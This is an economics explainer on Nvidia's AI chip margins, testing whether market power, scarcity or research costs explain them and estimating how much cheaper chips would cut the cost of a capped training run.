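# Chip Makers' Profit Margins, Competition and the Price of AI Training

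## From the price of a chip to the price of a training run

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers use accelerators to train models and then to run the finished models for users. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it does well on its training data. Nvidia sells more accelerators than anyone else and calls them GPUs. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD are merchant vendors, meaning they design accelerators to sell to others. Google and Amazon designed custom chips, the TPU and the Trainium respectively, for their own data centers and now also supply them to outside customers.

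Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after production costs. Some of that may come from market power, a seller's ability to hold its price above cost by selling less than it could profitably supply. Some may come from scarcity, because factories cannot make more chips in time, no matter who owns the design. The difference matters to advocates of an international limit on the size of training runs, which might reduce demand for chips and so lower their price. But a lower chip price reduces the cost of training only in proportion to the chips' share of that cost, which is smaller than one might expect from Nvidia's margin.

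### Who takes a share of the price

Nvidia designs its chips and writes the software that programmers use with them, but it does not own the factories that make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces the two large processor dies in the B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Memory makers such as SK hynix supply the B200's 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks that sit beside the processor. TSMC then joins the dies and memory into one package. If a package fails its test, its dies and memory are lost too, so failures raise the cost of each working package. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, also counts power-delivery parts, a circuit board, assembly and testing in the module's production cost. The price Nvidia pays each supplier already includes that supplier's profit.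 Memory is now the largest item, making up 63% of AI chip component costs in May 2026, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

A custom chip follows much the same route, except that a design partner such as Broadcom helps turn the cloud company's design into a finished product and takes a margin.

A server builder mounts eight accelerators in a box, or 72 in a rack, with ordinary processors and networking. A cloud company buys the servers, houses and powers them, and rents them out by the hour, adding its own profit margin.

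Because Nvidia prefers to sell these larger assemblies, the price of a single B200 is somewhat notional. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000. He then explained that the price would vary because the company would not sell just the chip, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. IntuitionLabs, drawing on a third-party guide, gives $30,000 to $50,000 for 2026, and $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the brokerage analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated the full cost of a 72-chip Blackwell rack, including the building, at about $5.9 million. He put the GPUs' share at 39%, which implies about $32,000 a chip. The example below uses $35,000.

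### Margins and markups

Three ratios describe what a seller keeps:

- Gross margin = (revenue − direct cost of the goods sold) / revenue
- Operating margin = (revenue − direct cost − research, sales and administration) / revenue
- Markup = (price − direct cost) / direct cost

People often confuse margin with markup, but the two differ greatly when margins are high. By the definition of gross margin, price = direct cost / (1 − gross margin). At a gross margin of 74.8%, about what Nvidia reports, the price is 1 / 0.252 = 3.97 times direct cost, which is a markup of 297%.

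By the same formula, if Nvidia halved its prices and its costs stayed the same, direct cost would go from 25.2% of revenue to 50.4%, and the gross margin would fall to just under 50%. Halving chip prices would be a large change but not an absurd one, because Nvidia would still be selling at almost twice its direct cost.

### Why a fixed amount of computation has a price worth knowing

A training cap is an agreed limit on the computation that may go into a single training run. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A follower is a state or firm behind the leading developers that wants to train a model at the size the cap allows.

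Without a cap, the computation a follower needs to match the leaders keeps growing. The computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka, in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), assumes that the computation used in the largest runs grows about 2.5-fold a year, and projects that the cost of one rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Under a cap, the follower needs a fixed number of FLOP, so it needs to know what they cost this year and next year, and whether it will pay more for them than the leaders did.

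### A worked example

Three steps lead from the price of a chip to the price of a run:

- Chip-hours = FLOP in the run / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)
- Cost per chip-hour = chip price / hours in the chip's working life, plus the hourly cost of other hardware, power and operations
- Cost of the run = chip-hours × cost per chip-hour

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2023. A B200 can do at most about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the run achieves 40% of that peak. It then takes 3.1 million chip-hours: 1,000 chips for about 129 days, or 10,000 chips for 13. (Training at 8-bit precision doubles the peak, and at the same utilization would halve every dollar figure that follows.)

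The price of a $35,000 chip, spread evenly over the 35,040 hours in four years, adds $1.00 to the cost of each hour. If Nvidia sold the chip at its estimated manufacturing cost of $6,400, the price would add $0.18 an hour. The difference of $0.82 an hour comes to $2.5 million over the whole run.

The $1.00 figure assumes four years of use with no idle time and no interest. Epoch AI's cost model of a large data center instead charges 24% of the purchase price per year, a rate that includes the cost of capital and allows a longer life, which gives $0.96. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) depreciates hardware at the pace at which newer chips improve, about 28% a year. Under its formula, a brand-new B200 costs $1.29 an hour. The assumed lifetime has a large effect. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if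 the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

To estimate the hourly cost of owning a chip, Matsuoka multiplies its price by 1.5 to cover the rest of the system, then adds electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour (plus 30% for cooling and losses) and $0.25 an hour for operations. He built the formula for serving models, but an hour of owning a chip costs about the same when training them. For a $35,000 B200, which draws a kilowatt, the total is $1.85 an hour, and the 10^25 FLOP run costs the chips' owner $5.7 million.

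That is the cost of using the chips, and it assumes the owner has other work for them afterwards. A follower with no chips has to buy them outright, and a thousand B200s at $35,000 each cost $35 million before servers and networking. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, and that the final training run used up $40 million of hardware value and energy.

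Firms that bought their chips years ago are in an even better position. Their hardware is paid for, so to keep running it they need to charge only enough to cover power and operations. Matsuoka estimates that in serving models, a newcomer buying at 2026 prices pays 3.2 times as much per unit of memory traffic as an incumbent running old chips. The ratio would differ for training, which depends more on arithmetic speed, where old chips do worse, but newcomers would still be at a disadvantage.

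### The same saving against a rental price

A follower that rents pays the market rate, which is hard to determine for a B200 in late 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis averages prices across cloud companies and marketplaces, giving the big clouds more weight (SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*), and lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour in an entry for April 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds a median posted price of $5.45 in November for the newest chips as a group, which mixes the B200 with cheaper models. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" rental price of $9.52 for the last week of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes sudden excess supply. These sources measure different things, so their figures probably shouldn't go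 on one chart.

A saving of $0.82 is 22% of a $3.68 rental rate, 15% of a $5.45 rate and only 9% of a $9.52 rate. When rental prices are high, the chip's purchase price is a smaller part of what the renter pays, so a cut in it saves the renter a smaller percentage. The renter gets that saving only if the cloud company passes it on. At the lowest of these rates, the example run costs $11.4 million to rent, about twice what it costs an owner under Matsuoka's formula. Cottier and colleagues found the same twofold gap, on average, when they priced past runs both ways. The gap has to cover the cloud company's buildings, financing, idle hours and profit.

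### How the cost of training divides

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. On average, 44% of the hardware and energy cost, which excludes buildings, went on accelerators, 29% on the rest of the server including the server maker's markup, 17% on the network between servers and 9% on energy. These shares are approximate because the split between chip and server rests on price comparisons for just three Nvidia chips, the newest of them the A100 of 2020, and because they assumed a constant share for the network.

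Epoch AI's newer figures do include buildings. In May 2026 it put the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion and the running cost at $0.9 billion a year. Servers made up 60% of the total cost of ownership (TCO), which is everything it costs to own and run the site over its life. Servers include more than accelerators, but Rasgon's 39% covers GPUs alone. Applying that share to Epoch AI's $38 billion gives $14.8 billion of GPUs, or $3.6 billion a year at the 24% annual charge, which is 42% of the yearly total of $8.5 billion. This calculation combines two models that weren't designed to be used together, but the result is very close to the older 44%.

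Staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues added up the full cost of developing four models, including experiments: GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. With staff's shares in the company included, researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the cost, computing hardware for 47–64%, and energy for 2–6%. Cottier and colleagues think Gemini Ultra's 49% staff share is unusually high, partly because Google gets its own TPUs cheaply.

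According to more recent company figures that Epoch AI compiled, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff of all kinds, so staff made up 41% of the combined total. The staff share was lower at two Chinese developers that are closer to being followers, at 25% for Minimax in the first three quarters of 2025 and 28% for Z.ai in the first half. If other followers are like these two, chip prices matter somewhat more to them than to the leaders.

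A training cap limits only the final run, which can be a small part of a leading developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest was spent finding out what works. A follower that can learn this from the leaders' publications or products avoids part of that expense, so the final run takes up a larger share of its budget.

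### What happens when chip prices halve

If all other costs stay the same, the percentage saved on a training run equals the chips' share of its cost times the percentage fall in chip prices. With accelerators at 44% of the hardware and energy cost, halving their price cuts that cost by about 22%.

| Whose cost | Chips' share | Saving if chip price halves | Saving if the $35,000 chip sells for $6,400 |
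|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, past runs (Cottier and colleagues) | 44% | 22% | 36% |
| Owner, one-gigawatt site (Epoch AI, with Rasgon's GPU share) | 42% | 21% | 34% |
| Owner, B200 at $35,000 (Matsuoka's formula) | 54% | 27% | 44% |
| Renter at $3.68 an hour, if the cloud passes on every dollar | 27% | 14% | 22% |
| Developer, staff and experiments included (Cottier and colleagues) | 23–31% | 11–16% | 19–26% |

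Matsuoka's formula gives the largest effect because it includes a smaller cost for the rest of the system and no interest. The last column shows an extreme case in which the vendor gives up its whole markup and earns nothing toward research. Even then, an owner pays well over half of the original cost.

The saving could be larger, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete systems, and competition strong enough to halve its chip prices might well lower those prices too. If everything but energy halved in price, the saving would be 45%, based on Cottier and colleagues' cost shares. That is an upper limit, because much of the other hardware comes from firms with far thinner margins.

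A follower under a fixed cap can wait for hardware to get cheaper instead of buying a cheaper chip now. Matsuoka assumes that the hardware cost of a FLOP falls by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and by 10% a year if the shortage lasts. It would therefore take about ten months of waiting to save 22% in the first case, and a little over two years in the second.

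## What economic theory says about high chip prices

An accelerator sells for several times what it costs to make, and the reason partly determines whether it is worth waiting for cheaper chips. If the price is high because factories are full, it should fall when demand falls. If it is high because one seller can set it largely as it likes, it may stay high even when demand falls. If the high price funds research, pushing it down could make later chips worse.

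### Who holds which explanation

The argument that Nvidia has market power starts with its market share. In *AI Token Futures Market*, Xing (2026) puts Nvidia's share of high-end AI chips at over 80% and compares its position to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Xing argues that Nvidia's own pricing decisions largely set prices. A large share isn't enough by itself, because customers might switch to a rival. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) attribute customer lock-in to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Customers whose code relies on CUDA have to adapt and retest it before switching, so a rival has to offer a discount that covers the cost of that work.

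This argument is weakest for Nvidia's largest customers. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel said that about 60% of the company's revenue comes from five giant cloud companies, which can afford to write their own low-level software.

Litowitz and colleagues attribute today's high margins to scarcity. Chip production can't keep up with demand, and buyers pay high prices because they would lose too much by waiting. Economists use the term "scarcity rent" for the part of a price that comes from a shortage. Litowitz and colleagues expect margins to shrink once supply catches up. Huang agrees that there is a shortage, but told Patel that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years.

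Huang says Nvidia has succeeded because its systems do the most work for their total cost of ownership. According to Litowitz and colleagues, he has argued that a rival's chip would be too expensive even if it were free. He told Patel that Nvidia spent 20 years on CUDA, losing money for most of that time, and that its engineers often double the speed of a customer's software.

If a free chip does half as much work as one of Nvidia's, a buyer needs two of them to replace it. Under Matsuoka's formula for the cost of owning a chip, everything other than the chip itself comes to about $30,000 over four years for each chip. Two free chips would then cost about $60,000 to own, the same as one Nvidia chip bought for $30,000. In a building with no spare power, the free chips are an even worse deal, because the owner can't install the second one and loses the revenue from it.

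Huang is not a neutral source, and his claim depends on how much slower the rival really is. A better product is also one of the ways a firm gets market power, so a firm can have both. The research explanation adds the claim that current profits pay for the development of future chips.

### The Lerner index

Economists' usual measure of market power is the Lerner index:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

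The Lerner index is a product's price minus its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), divided by the price. If one more chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the index is 0.75. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% is close to that, but a gross margin uses the average direct cost of all the chips sold, which may differ from the cost of the next one.

Hall, a Stanford economist, explains that the index is zero for a firm that takes the market price as given and produces until its marginal cost equals that price. A firm that can choose its price earns the most profit when the index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%. Hall's formula assumes that this percentage is the same at every price. If market power alone explained Nvidia's margin, the elasticity would be about 1.3.

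The difficulty is deciding what counts as marginal cost. When factories are full, supplying one more chip means taking it from another buyer, who would have paid $40,000. The index is zero if that forgone sale counts as a cost, and 0.75 if only materials and manufacturing count. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* makes this point about power plants, arguing that in a well-functioning competitive market even those that run only at peak times earn more than their fuel costs, because nobody would build them otherwise.

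Research causes a different problem, because it lowers the vendor's profit margin but not its Lerner index. Say the design cost $20 million and the vendor sells 2,000 chips. Research then adds $10,000 to the average cost of a chip, and the vendor keeps half of its revenue instead of three quarters. The Lerner index is still 0.75, because one more chip needs no more research. Abba Lerner intended the index to work this way. Elzinga and Mills (2011) recount in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power* that his 1934 paper turned attention away from a monopolist's profits and toward the waste caused when a high price keeps out buyers who would have paid the cost of production.

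In *Understanding Competitive Pricing and Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Borenstein calls it a myth that a firm with large fixed costs needs market power to survive. A power plant can recover its construction cost from what it earns in the hours when electricity is scarce. This reasoning fits chip designs less well, because a finished design can be used in any number of chips. If many firms could use it, competition would push the price down to manufacturing cost whenever factories had spare capacity. The designer would then need either shortages or some market power to recover its research costs.

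The same 0.75 is compatible with all three explanations. Elzinga and Mills conclude that the index is better at showing how much discretion a firm has over its price than at showing whether the firm can keep charging a monopoly price.

### A market with 100 buyers

A small example shows where the explanations differ. Each of 100 buyers wants 60 − P chips a year, where P is the price in thousands of dollars, so each wants 20 chips at a price of $40,000 and 25 at $35,000. A chip costs $10,000 to make, and the factories can make 2,000 a year.

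If many small sellers share those factories and take the price as given, the price settles at $40,000, where buyers want exactly 2,000 chips. A single seller with unlimited capacity would charge $35,000, halfway between its cost and the $60,000 at which buyers stop buying, and would sell 2,500 chips. But with only 2,000 chips to sell, it would charge $40,000, the same price as many small sellers.

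Now remove some buyers:

| Buyers | Many price-taking sellers | Single seller | Single seller that has already paid for its supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 80 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 60 | $26,700 | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| 40 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 |

A fall in the number of buyers reduces the scarcity rent, but it doesn't necessarily lower a monopolist's price. With 80 or more buyers, the price is the same whether there is one seller or many. At 60 buyers, price-taking sellers still use all their factories and accept $26,700 per chip. A single seller instead makes 1,500 chips, leaves a quarter of its capacity idle and keeps the price at $35,000, which earns it $37.5 million after manufacturing costs, compared with $33.3 million if it sold all 2,000.

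With 60 buyers, the single seller's price consists of $10,000 of manufacturing cost, $16,700 of scarcity rent that competing sellers would also have collected, and $8,300 from market power. With 100 buyers, the market-power part is zero, even though there is only one seller.

The last column matters because chip vendors order far ahead. Patel cited filings showing that Nvidia had committed to buy almost $100 billion of manufacturing, memory and packaging. If the seller must pay for 2,000 chips whether or not it sells them, the $10,000 cost of each chip no longer affects its pricing, and it maximizes profit by maximizing revenue. With 60 buyers, it does that by selling 1,800 chips at $30,000 each, for $54 million, and leaving 200 unsold. A sudden fall in demand might therefore lower even a monopolist's price for as long as the old orders last. Once the vendor can order less, the price goes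 back up to $35,000.

In principle, the elasticity of demand could help to separate the explanations. According to *Measuring Market Power in U.S. Industry*, a given markup implies less competitive behavior when market demand is more elastic. In the example with 100 buyers, demand at $40,000 has an elasticity of 2. The index of 0.75 is well above 1 divided by that elasticity, or 0.5, so a seller free to choose its output would lower its price. A margin that high is a sign that factories are full. With 60 buyers and price-taking sellers, the index is 0.63 and the elasticity is only 0.8. A monopolist facing such inelastic demand would raise its price, so those sellers must be competing. The test requires a decent estimate of the elasticity, which a margin alone doesn't provide.

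The example also takes the supply of 2,000 chips as given, but that number depends on earlier decisions about how much capacity to build. If production could expand freely at $10,000 a chip, competing sellers facing 100 buyers would produce 5,000 chips and the price would fall to $10,000, while a single seller would stop at 2,500 chips. Some apparent scarcity can therefore be the result of market power that a firm exercised a few years earlier, when it decided how much to order.

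Nvidia may not charge as much as a shortage allows. Huang told Patel that the company never sells to the highest bidder, fills orders roughly in the sequence they arrive, and doesn't raise a quoted price when demand jumps. Suppose the single seller holds its price at $35,000 while there are still 100 buyers. They ask for 2,500 chips and get 2,000, each worth $40,000. The $5,000 difference is scarcity rent that goes to the buyer, such as a cloud company that can rent the chip out at a high rate. If 20 buyers then leave, the queue disappears and the seller's price doesn't change. Under this policy, weaker demand would shorten waiting times and lower rental rates before it lowered the seller's price.

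### Which buyers leave

The 100 buyers in the example so far are identical, but real buyers differ. A leading AI lab racing its rivals may care less about the price of a chip than a company that wants to automate its paperwork.

Suppose 50 of the buyers are labs that each want 70 − P chips, and the other 50 are ordinary firms that each want 50 − P. Total demand is the same as before at any price up to $50,000, so the starting price is still $40,000. If 40 labs leave, the single seller's best price falls to $31,700, and the price with price-taking sellers falls to $20,000. If 40 ordinary firms leave instead, the single seller's best price is $38,300, and the price with price-taking sellers is $33,300.

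A monopoly price can therefore fall quite a bit when demand falls, if the buyers who leave are the ones who would have paid almost anything. The seller had set its price with them in mind, and the remaining buyers are more sensitive to price. This is one reason it matters whose demand a training cap would reduce.

### Several sellers in a chain

Nvidia's suppliers and the cloud companies earn margins too, and some of them may also have market power. When each firm in a supply chain adds a monopoly markup, the final price is higher than if one firm owned the whole chain, an effect economists call double marginalization.

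In the market with 60 buyers, suppose one supplier makes the complete chip for $10,000 and sells it to one vendor, which has no other costs. The vendor sets its price halfway between the supplier's price and $60,000. Knowing this, the supplier earns the most by charging $35,000, so the vendor charges $47,500 and buyers take only 750 chips. The two firms together earn $28.1 million. A single combined firm would have charged $35,000 and earned $37.5 million, so both buyers and sellers are worse off with two separate firms.

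The vendor's margin in this chain is 26% and the supplier's is 71%, so a modest margin at the last step doesn't prove that a price is competitive. The firms can avoid the problem by agreeing on quantities as well as prices, and large advance orders may partly do this.

The result is different when factories are full. With 100 buyers and 2,000 chips, the supplier can raise its price from $10,000 to $20,000 and buyers still pay $40,000, so the vendor keeps less. The vendor prefers to sell fewer chips at a higher price only if the supplier charges more than $20,000. A powerful memory maker therefore takes money mainly from Nvidia during a shortage, but also from Nvidia's customers when there is spare capacity.

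Custom chips also come through a chain of suppliers that charge margins. Patel suggested that a buyer who pays Nvidia a 70% margin could save money with a custom chip even if it is a good deal worse. Huang replied that the suppliers of custom chips have margins of about 65%, and questioned how much the buyer would save. On a chip that costs $10,000 to make, margins of 70% and 65% give prices of $33,300 and $28,600, a saving of 14%. The 65% is Huang's estimate of his competitors' margins, and the saving is larger if the design partner's margin applies to only part of the chip's cost.

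### Chips that compete with next year's chips

An accelerator sold today reduces demand for accelerators next year, because its owner still has it. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that this feature of durable goods could destroy a monopolist's power over price. Once the buyers willing to pay the most have bought, the seller is tempted to cut its price to reach the rest. Buyers who expect the cut will wait for it, even if they would have paid the higher price.

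Litowitz and colleagues apply the idea to AI chips with a two-period formula. Some buyers value a chip at y and others at a lower amount x, and buyers count a benefit in the next period as worth d times the same benefit today. A keen buyer who waits pays x next period, which is worth d(y − x) now. To sell to that buyer today, the seller can charge at most

First-period price = dx + (1 − d)y

If a chip is worth $40,000 to buyers who expect its price to fall to $20,000, patient buyers who value a dollar of later benefit at 90 cents today will pay only $22,000 now. Buyers in a hurry, who value that later dollar at 10 cents, will pay $38,000. According to the Coase conjecture, if there are many types of buyer and they lose almost nothing by waiting, the seller has to start near the competitive price.

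Nvidia seems an obvious candidate for the theory. Litowitz and colleagues point out that it announces new generations well ahead and that each handles roughly five times as much work from users as the last. Yet its margin is about 75%. They attribute this to buyers being in too much of a hurry to wait, which means a low d in the formula. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until buyers are less rushed. d might be higher for a follower waiting under a training cap.

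The conjecture also assumes that the seller can't commit to keeping its price up. Huang's policy of honoring quoted prices when demand is strong might help Nvidia build a reputation for keeping to its prices. But he was explaining why Nvidia doesn't raise prices, and a promise not to cut them in a slump would be harder to keep.

New chip generations tend to reduce the resale value of old chips even if list prices don't fall. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) compares the effect with Tesla's price cuts, after which the value of used Teslas fell by 25–30% a year. Nvidia isn't cutting its prices, but selling a much better chip at a similar price has much the same effect on the old chip's resale value.

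A fall in demand hurts sellers more when departing buyers can resell their chips. Suppose the 40 buyers who leave the example market each sell the 20 chips they bought last year, and that used chips are as good as new. Losing those buyers would not by itself change the single seller's best price of $35,000, but the 800 resold chips lower it to $28,300. With price-taking sellers, the resold chips lower the price from $26,700 to $13,300.

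### Intel with and without AMD

The best-known attempt to quantify durability, competition and research together is *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011). It uses quarterly data for 1993–2004 to model the PC processor market, in which Intel and AMD sold 95% of the chips.

Each quarter in the model, consumers decide whether to keep the processor they have or buy a new one, considering how prices and quality are likely to change. Each firm chooses a price and a research budget. Research either fails or improves the firm's processor by 20%, and more spending raises the chance of success. A firm that is behind gets more from each dollar, because it can learn from the leader. Goettler and Gordon tuned the model until it roughly matched the real averages for prices, market shares, research spending and the pace of improvement. They then simulated the industry without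 AMD, and also with Intel competing against an exact copy of itself.

| | Intel and AMD | Two equal Intels | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $147 | $297 |
| Margin over production cost, as a share of price | about 77% | about 71% | about 85% |
| Quarters in which the best processor improved | 60% | 50% | 62% |
| Consumer surplus | $2,978 billion | $3,012 billion | $2,857 billion |
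| Industry profit | $408 billion | $400 billion | $567 billion |

Goettler and Gordon report markups over cost (3.43, 2.42 and 5.67), which the table converts into margins. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Consumer surplus and profit are both discounted totals over the whole simulation.

Without AMD, prices are about 50% higher and consumers lose about $12 billion a year. But processors improve 4.2% faster, because a monopolist competes only with the processors it has already sold. It has to give owners a reason to upgrade, and it can charge more when they do. It spends about twice as much on research as the two firms combined spend when they compete.

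For accelerators, the model's most useful result may be its profit margins. With a serious rival in the market, the average seller still keeps about 77% of the price after production costs. Even two equally strong firms like Intel would keep about 71%. The model has no limit on production, so none of this profit comes from a shortage of chips. A margin like Nvidia's can evidently persist despite a serious competitor, and a rival's arrival can cut prices by a third while reducing the margin by only eight percentage points.

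In Goettler and Gordon's model, a monopolist charges more when it takes the durability of its chips into account than when it ignores it. When Intel was the only seller and disregarded the effect of today's sales on future demand, its average price fell from $297 to $143. A seller that looks ahead charges more because a customer who buys now probably won't buy again soon. This doesn't quite contradict Coase, since durability in the model still limits the harm that a monopoly does to consumers, though partly through its effect on research.

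The finding that a monopolist innovates faster probably applies less well to AI accelerators. It depends on replacement purchases, which made up 82% of PC sales in 2004, and Goettler and Gordon found that it reverses if first-time buyers arrive fast enough. Patel said Nvidia's revenue had doubled every year for years. At that rate, sales from four or more years ago add up to only an eighth of this year's, so most accelerators sold now must be additions rather than replacements. A training cap that slowed this growth would make the market more like the PC market, where the vendor has to persuade customers who already own its chips to upgrade.

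The model also leaves out resale, which was rare for PC processors, and the entry of new firms. In the model, consumers do best when Intel keeps AMD out of 40% of the market, because they gain more from faster innovation than they lose from higher prices.

### What happens when costs rise or a rival enters

In theory, the way prices respond to a rise in costs should distinguish scarcity from market power. If the cost of a chip rises from $10,000 to $14,000 while factories are full, the price in the example stays at $40,000, because that was already the highest price at which all 2,000 chips would sell. With 60 buyers and spare capacity, the single seller raises its price from $35,000 to $37,000. The share of the cost increase that reaches buyers, called pass-through, is one half in this case because the example uses straight-line demand. Under Hall's formula, with the same elasticity at every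 price, a seller with a 75% margin raises its price by $4 for every extra dollar of cost.

Nvidia's customers recently faced such an increase. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, reported that some of the largest had been told to expect servers to cost over 15% more in many cases, as memory prices soared. Semafor's *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (2026) took this as evidence of the memory makers' leverage over the AI industry. If Nvidia had already been charging as much as the shortage allowed, higher costs alone would not have raised its prices. The increase is consistent with market power, but also with Huang's account that Nvidia holds its prices below what the market would bear, which would have left it room to raise them. Demand may also have grown at the same time.

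A new rival's effect on prices depends on where it gets its chips made. Patel cited an estimate that AI would use 60% of the capacity of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If a rival in the 100-buyer market takes over existing capacity for 500 chips, the total supply stays at 2,000 chips and the price stays at $40,000. If it instead adds capacity for 1,000 more chips, the price falls to $30,000. When factories have spare capacity, a rival can lower the price without adding any. With 60 buyers, for example, competition between two equal sellers that each choose how many chips to make leads to a price of $26,700, compared with $35,000 for a single seller.

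| What happens | If market power explains the price | If scarcity explains it | If research and a better system explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand falls | The price may hold while capacity goes idle. It falls if the vendor has prepaid for supply, if the least price-sensitive buyers leave, or if they resell their chips. | The price falls toward manufacturing cost while factories stay full. A vendor that had been rationing chips loses its queue first. | The price keeps its premium over slower chips. Research costs more per chip sold, so a lasting fall in demand puts research budgets at risk. |
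| Costs rise | The price rises, by anything from a fraction of the increase to several times as much, depending on demand. | The price barely moves and the vendor's margin shrinks, unless it had been charging less than the market would bear. | The price rises if rivals' costs rise too. If only the vendor's costs rise, it absorbs most of the increase. |
| A rival enters | The price falls even if total capacity stays the same, though margins can remain high. | The price falls only if the rival adds to the total supply of chips. | The price falls as far as the rival closes the gap in performance and software. Research may speed up or slow down. |

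## What the chip sellers' accounts show

Of the three explanations for Nvidia's margin, research spending is the easiest to check, because companies publish it. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it explains only a small part of the margin, but they are much less useful for distinguishing the effect of scarcity from that of market power.

### Nvidia's margins since 2018

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so most of fiscal 2027 falls in 2026. Nvidia calls its latest quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026, the third quarter of fiscal 2027, but news sites may call it the third quarter of 2026, as TechPowerUp did in *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Some fiscal years also have an extra week. Nvidia forecasts sales of $130 billion for the current quarter, 12% more than in the last quarter, but the current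 quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly sales would grow by only about 4%.

For the October quarter, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8%, operating expenses of $9.2 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. The table compares that quarter with earlier years, using the company's annual reports up to fiscal 2025 and its results for the first nine months of fiscal 2026 (NVIDIA, 2025).

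| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating expenses, share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 | $11.7 billion | 61% | 29% | 32% |
| Fiscal 2020 | $10.9 billion | 62% | 36% | 26% |
| Fiscal 2021 | $16.7 billion | 62% | 35% | 27% |
| Fiscal 2022 | $26.9 billion | 65% | 28% | 37% |
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0 billion | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | 73% | 19% | 54% |
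| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | 75% | 13% | 62% |
| Fiscal 2026, first nine months | $147.8 billion | 69% | 11% | 58% |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | 75% | 8% | 67% |

Nvidia was already selling its products for about 2.6 times their direct cost in fiscal 2019, when its largest business was graphics cards for games. The AI boom raised that ratio to about four. Its operating margin rose much more, from 32% to 67%, because revenue grew far faster than spending on research and staff.

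The dip in fiscal 2026 came mostly from a write-off rather than from lower prices. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had made for China, after the US government restricted exports of it. Without that charge and a small later reversal, the gross margin for the nine months would have been about 72%. Writing off unsold chips can therefore lower a company's gross margin even if the chips it did sell were as profitable as before.

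### Whether research costs explain the margin

Research, sales and administration together came to 8% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. To see how much of the price these costs could justify, suppose Nvidia sold the same products at the same cost but kept an operating margin of only 20%:

- Total costs = $115.8 billion − $77.5 billion = $38.3 billion
- Revenue needed = $38.3 billion / 0.8 = $47.9 billion
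- Fall in prices = 1 − 47.9 / 115.8 = 59%

At a 20% operating margin, a $35,000 chip would sell for about $14,500. If accelerators make up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a training run, as Cottier and colleagues estimated for past runs, the run would cost its owner about 26% less. The choice of 20% is somewhat arbitrary, but even at a 40% margin, which would be high for most manufacturers, prices would be 45% lower than they are now. This is only an accounting exercise, because while factories are full, such a price cut would mostly lengthen the queue for chips.

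The trend over time also counts against the research explanation. Between the October quarters of 2024 and 2026, Nvidia's revenue grew 3.3-fold and its operating expenses 2.1-fold, so those expenses fell from 12% of revenue to 8%. If Nvidia set its prices to recover research costs, its gross margin should have fallen by about four percentage points. Instead it went from 74.6% to 74.8%, and operating profit rose by about four percentage points as a share of revenue.

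The cost of developing a single chip generation leads to a similar conclusion. Huang has put the development cost of Blackwell at about $10 billion. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, which makes the development cost $2,000 to $2,200 a chip, or about 6% of a $35,000 price. The true figure may be lower, because the $10 billion could include more than Blackwell. Tom's Hardware describes it as spending on Nvidia's modern GPU architectures and designs.

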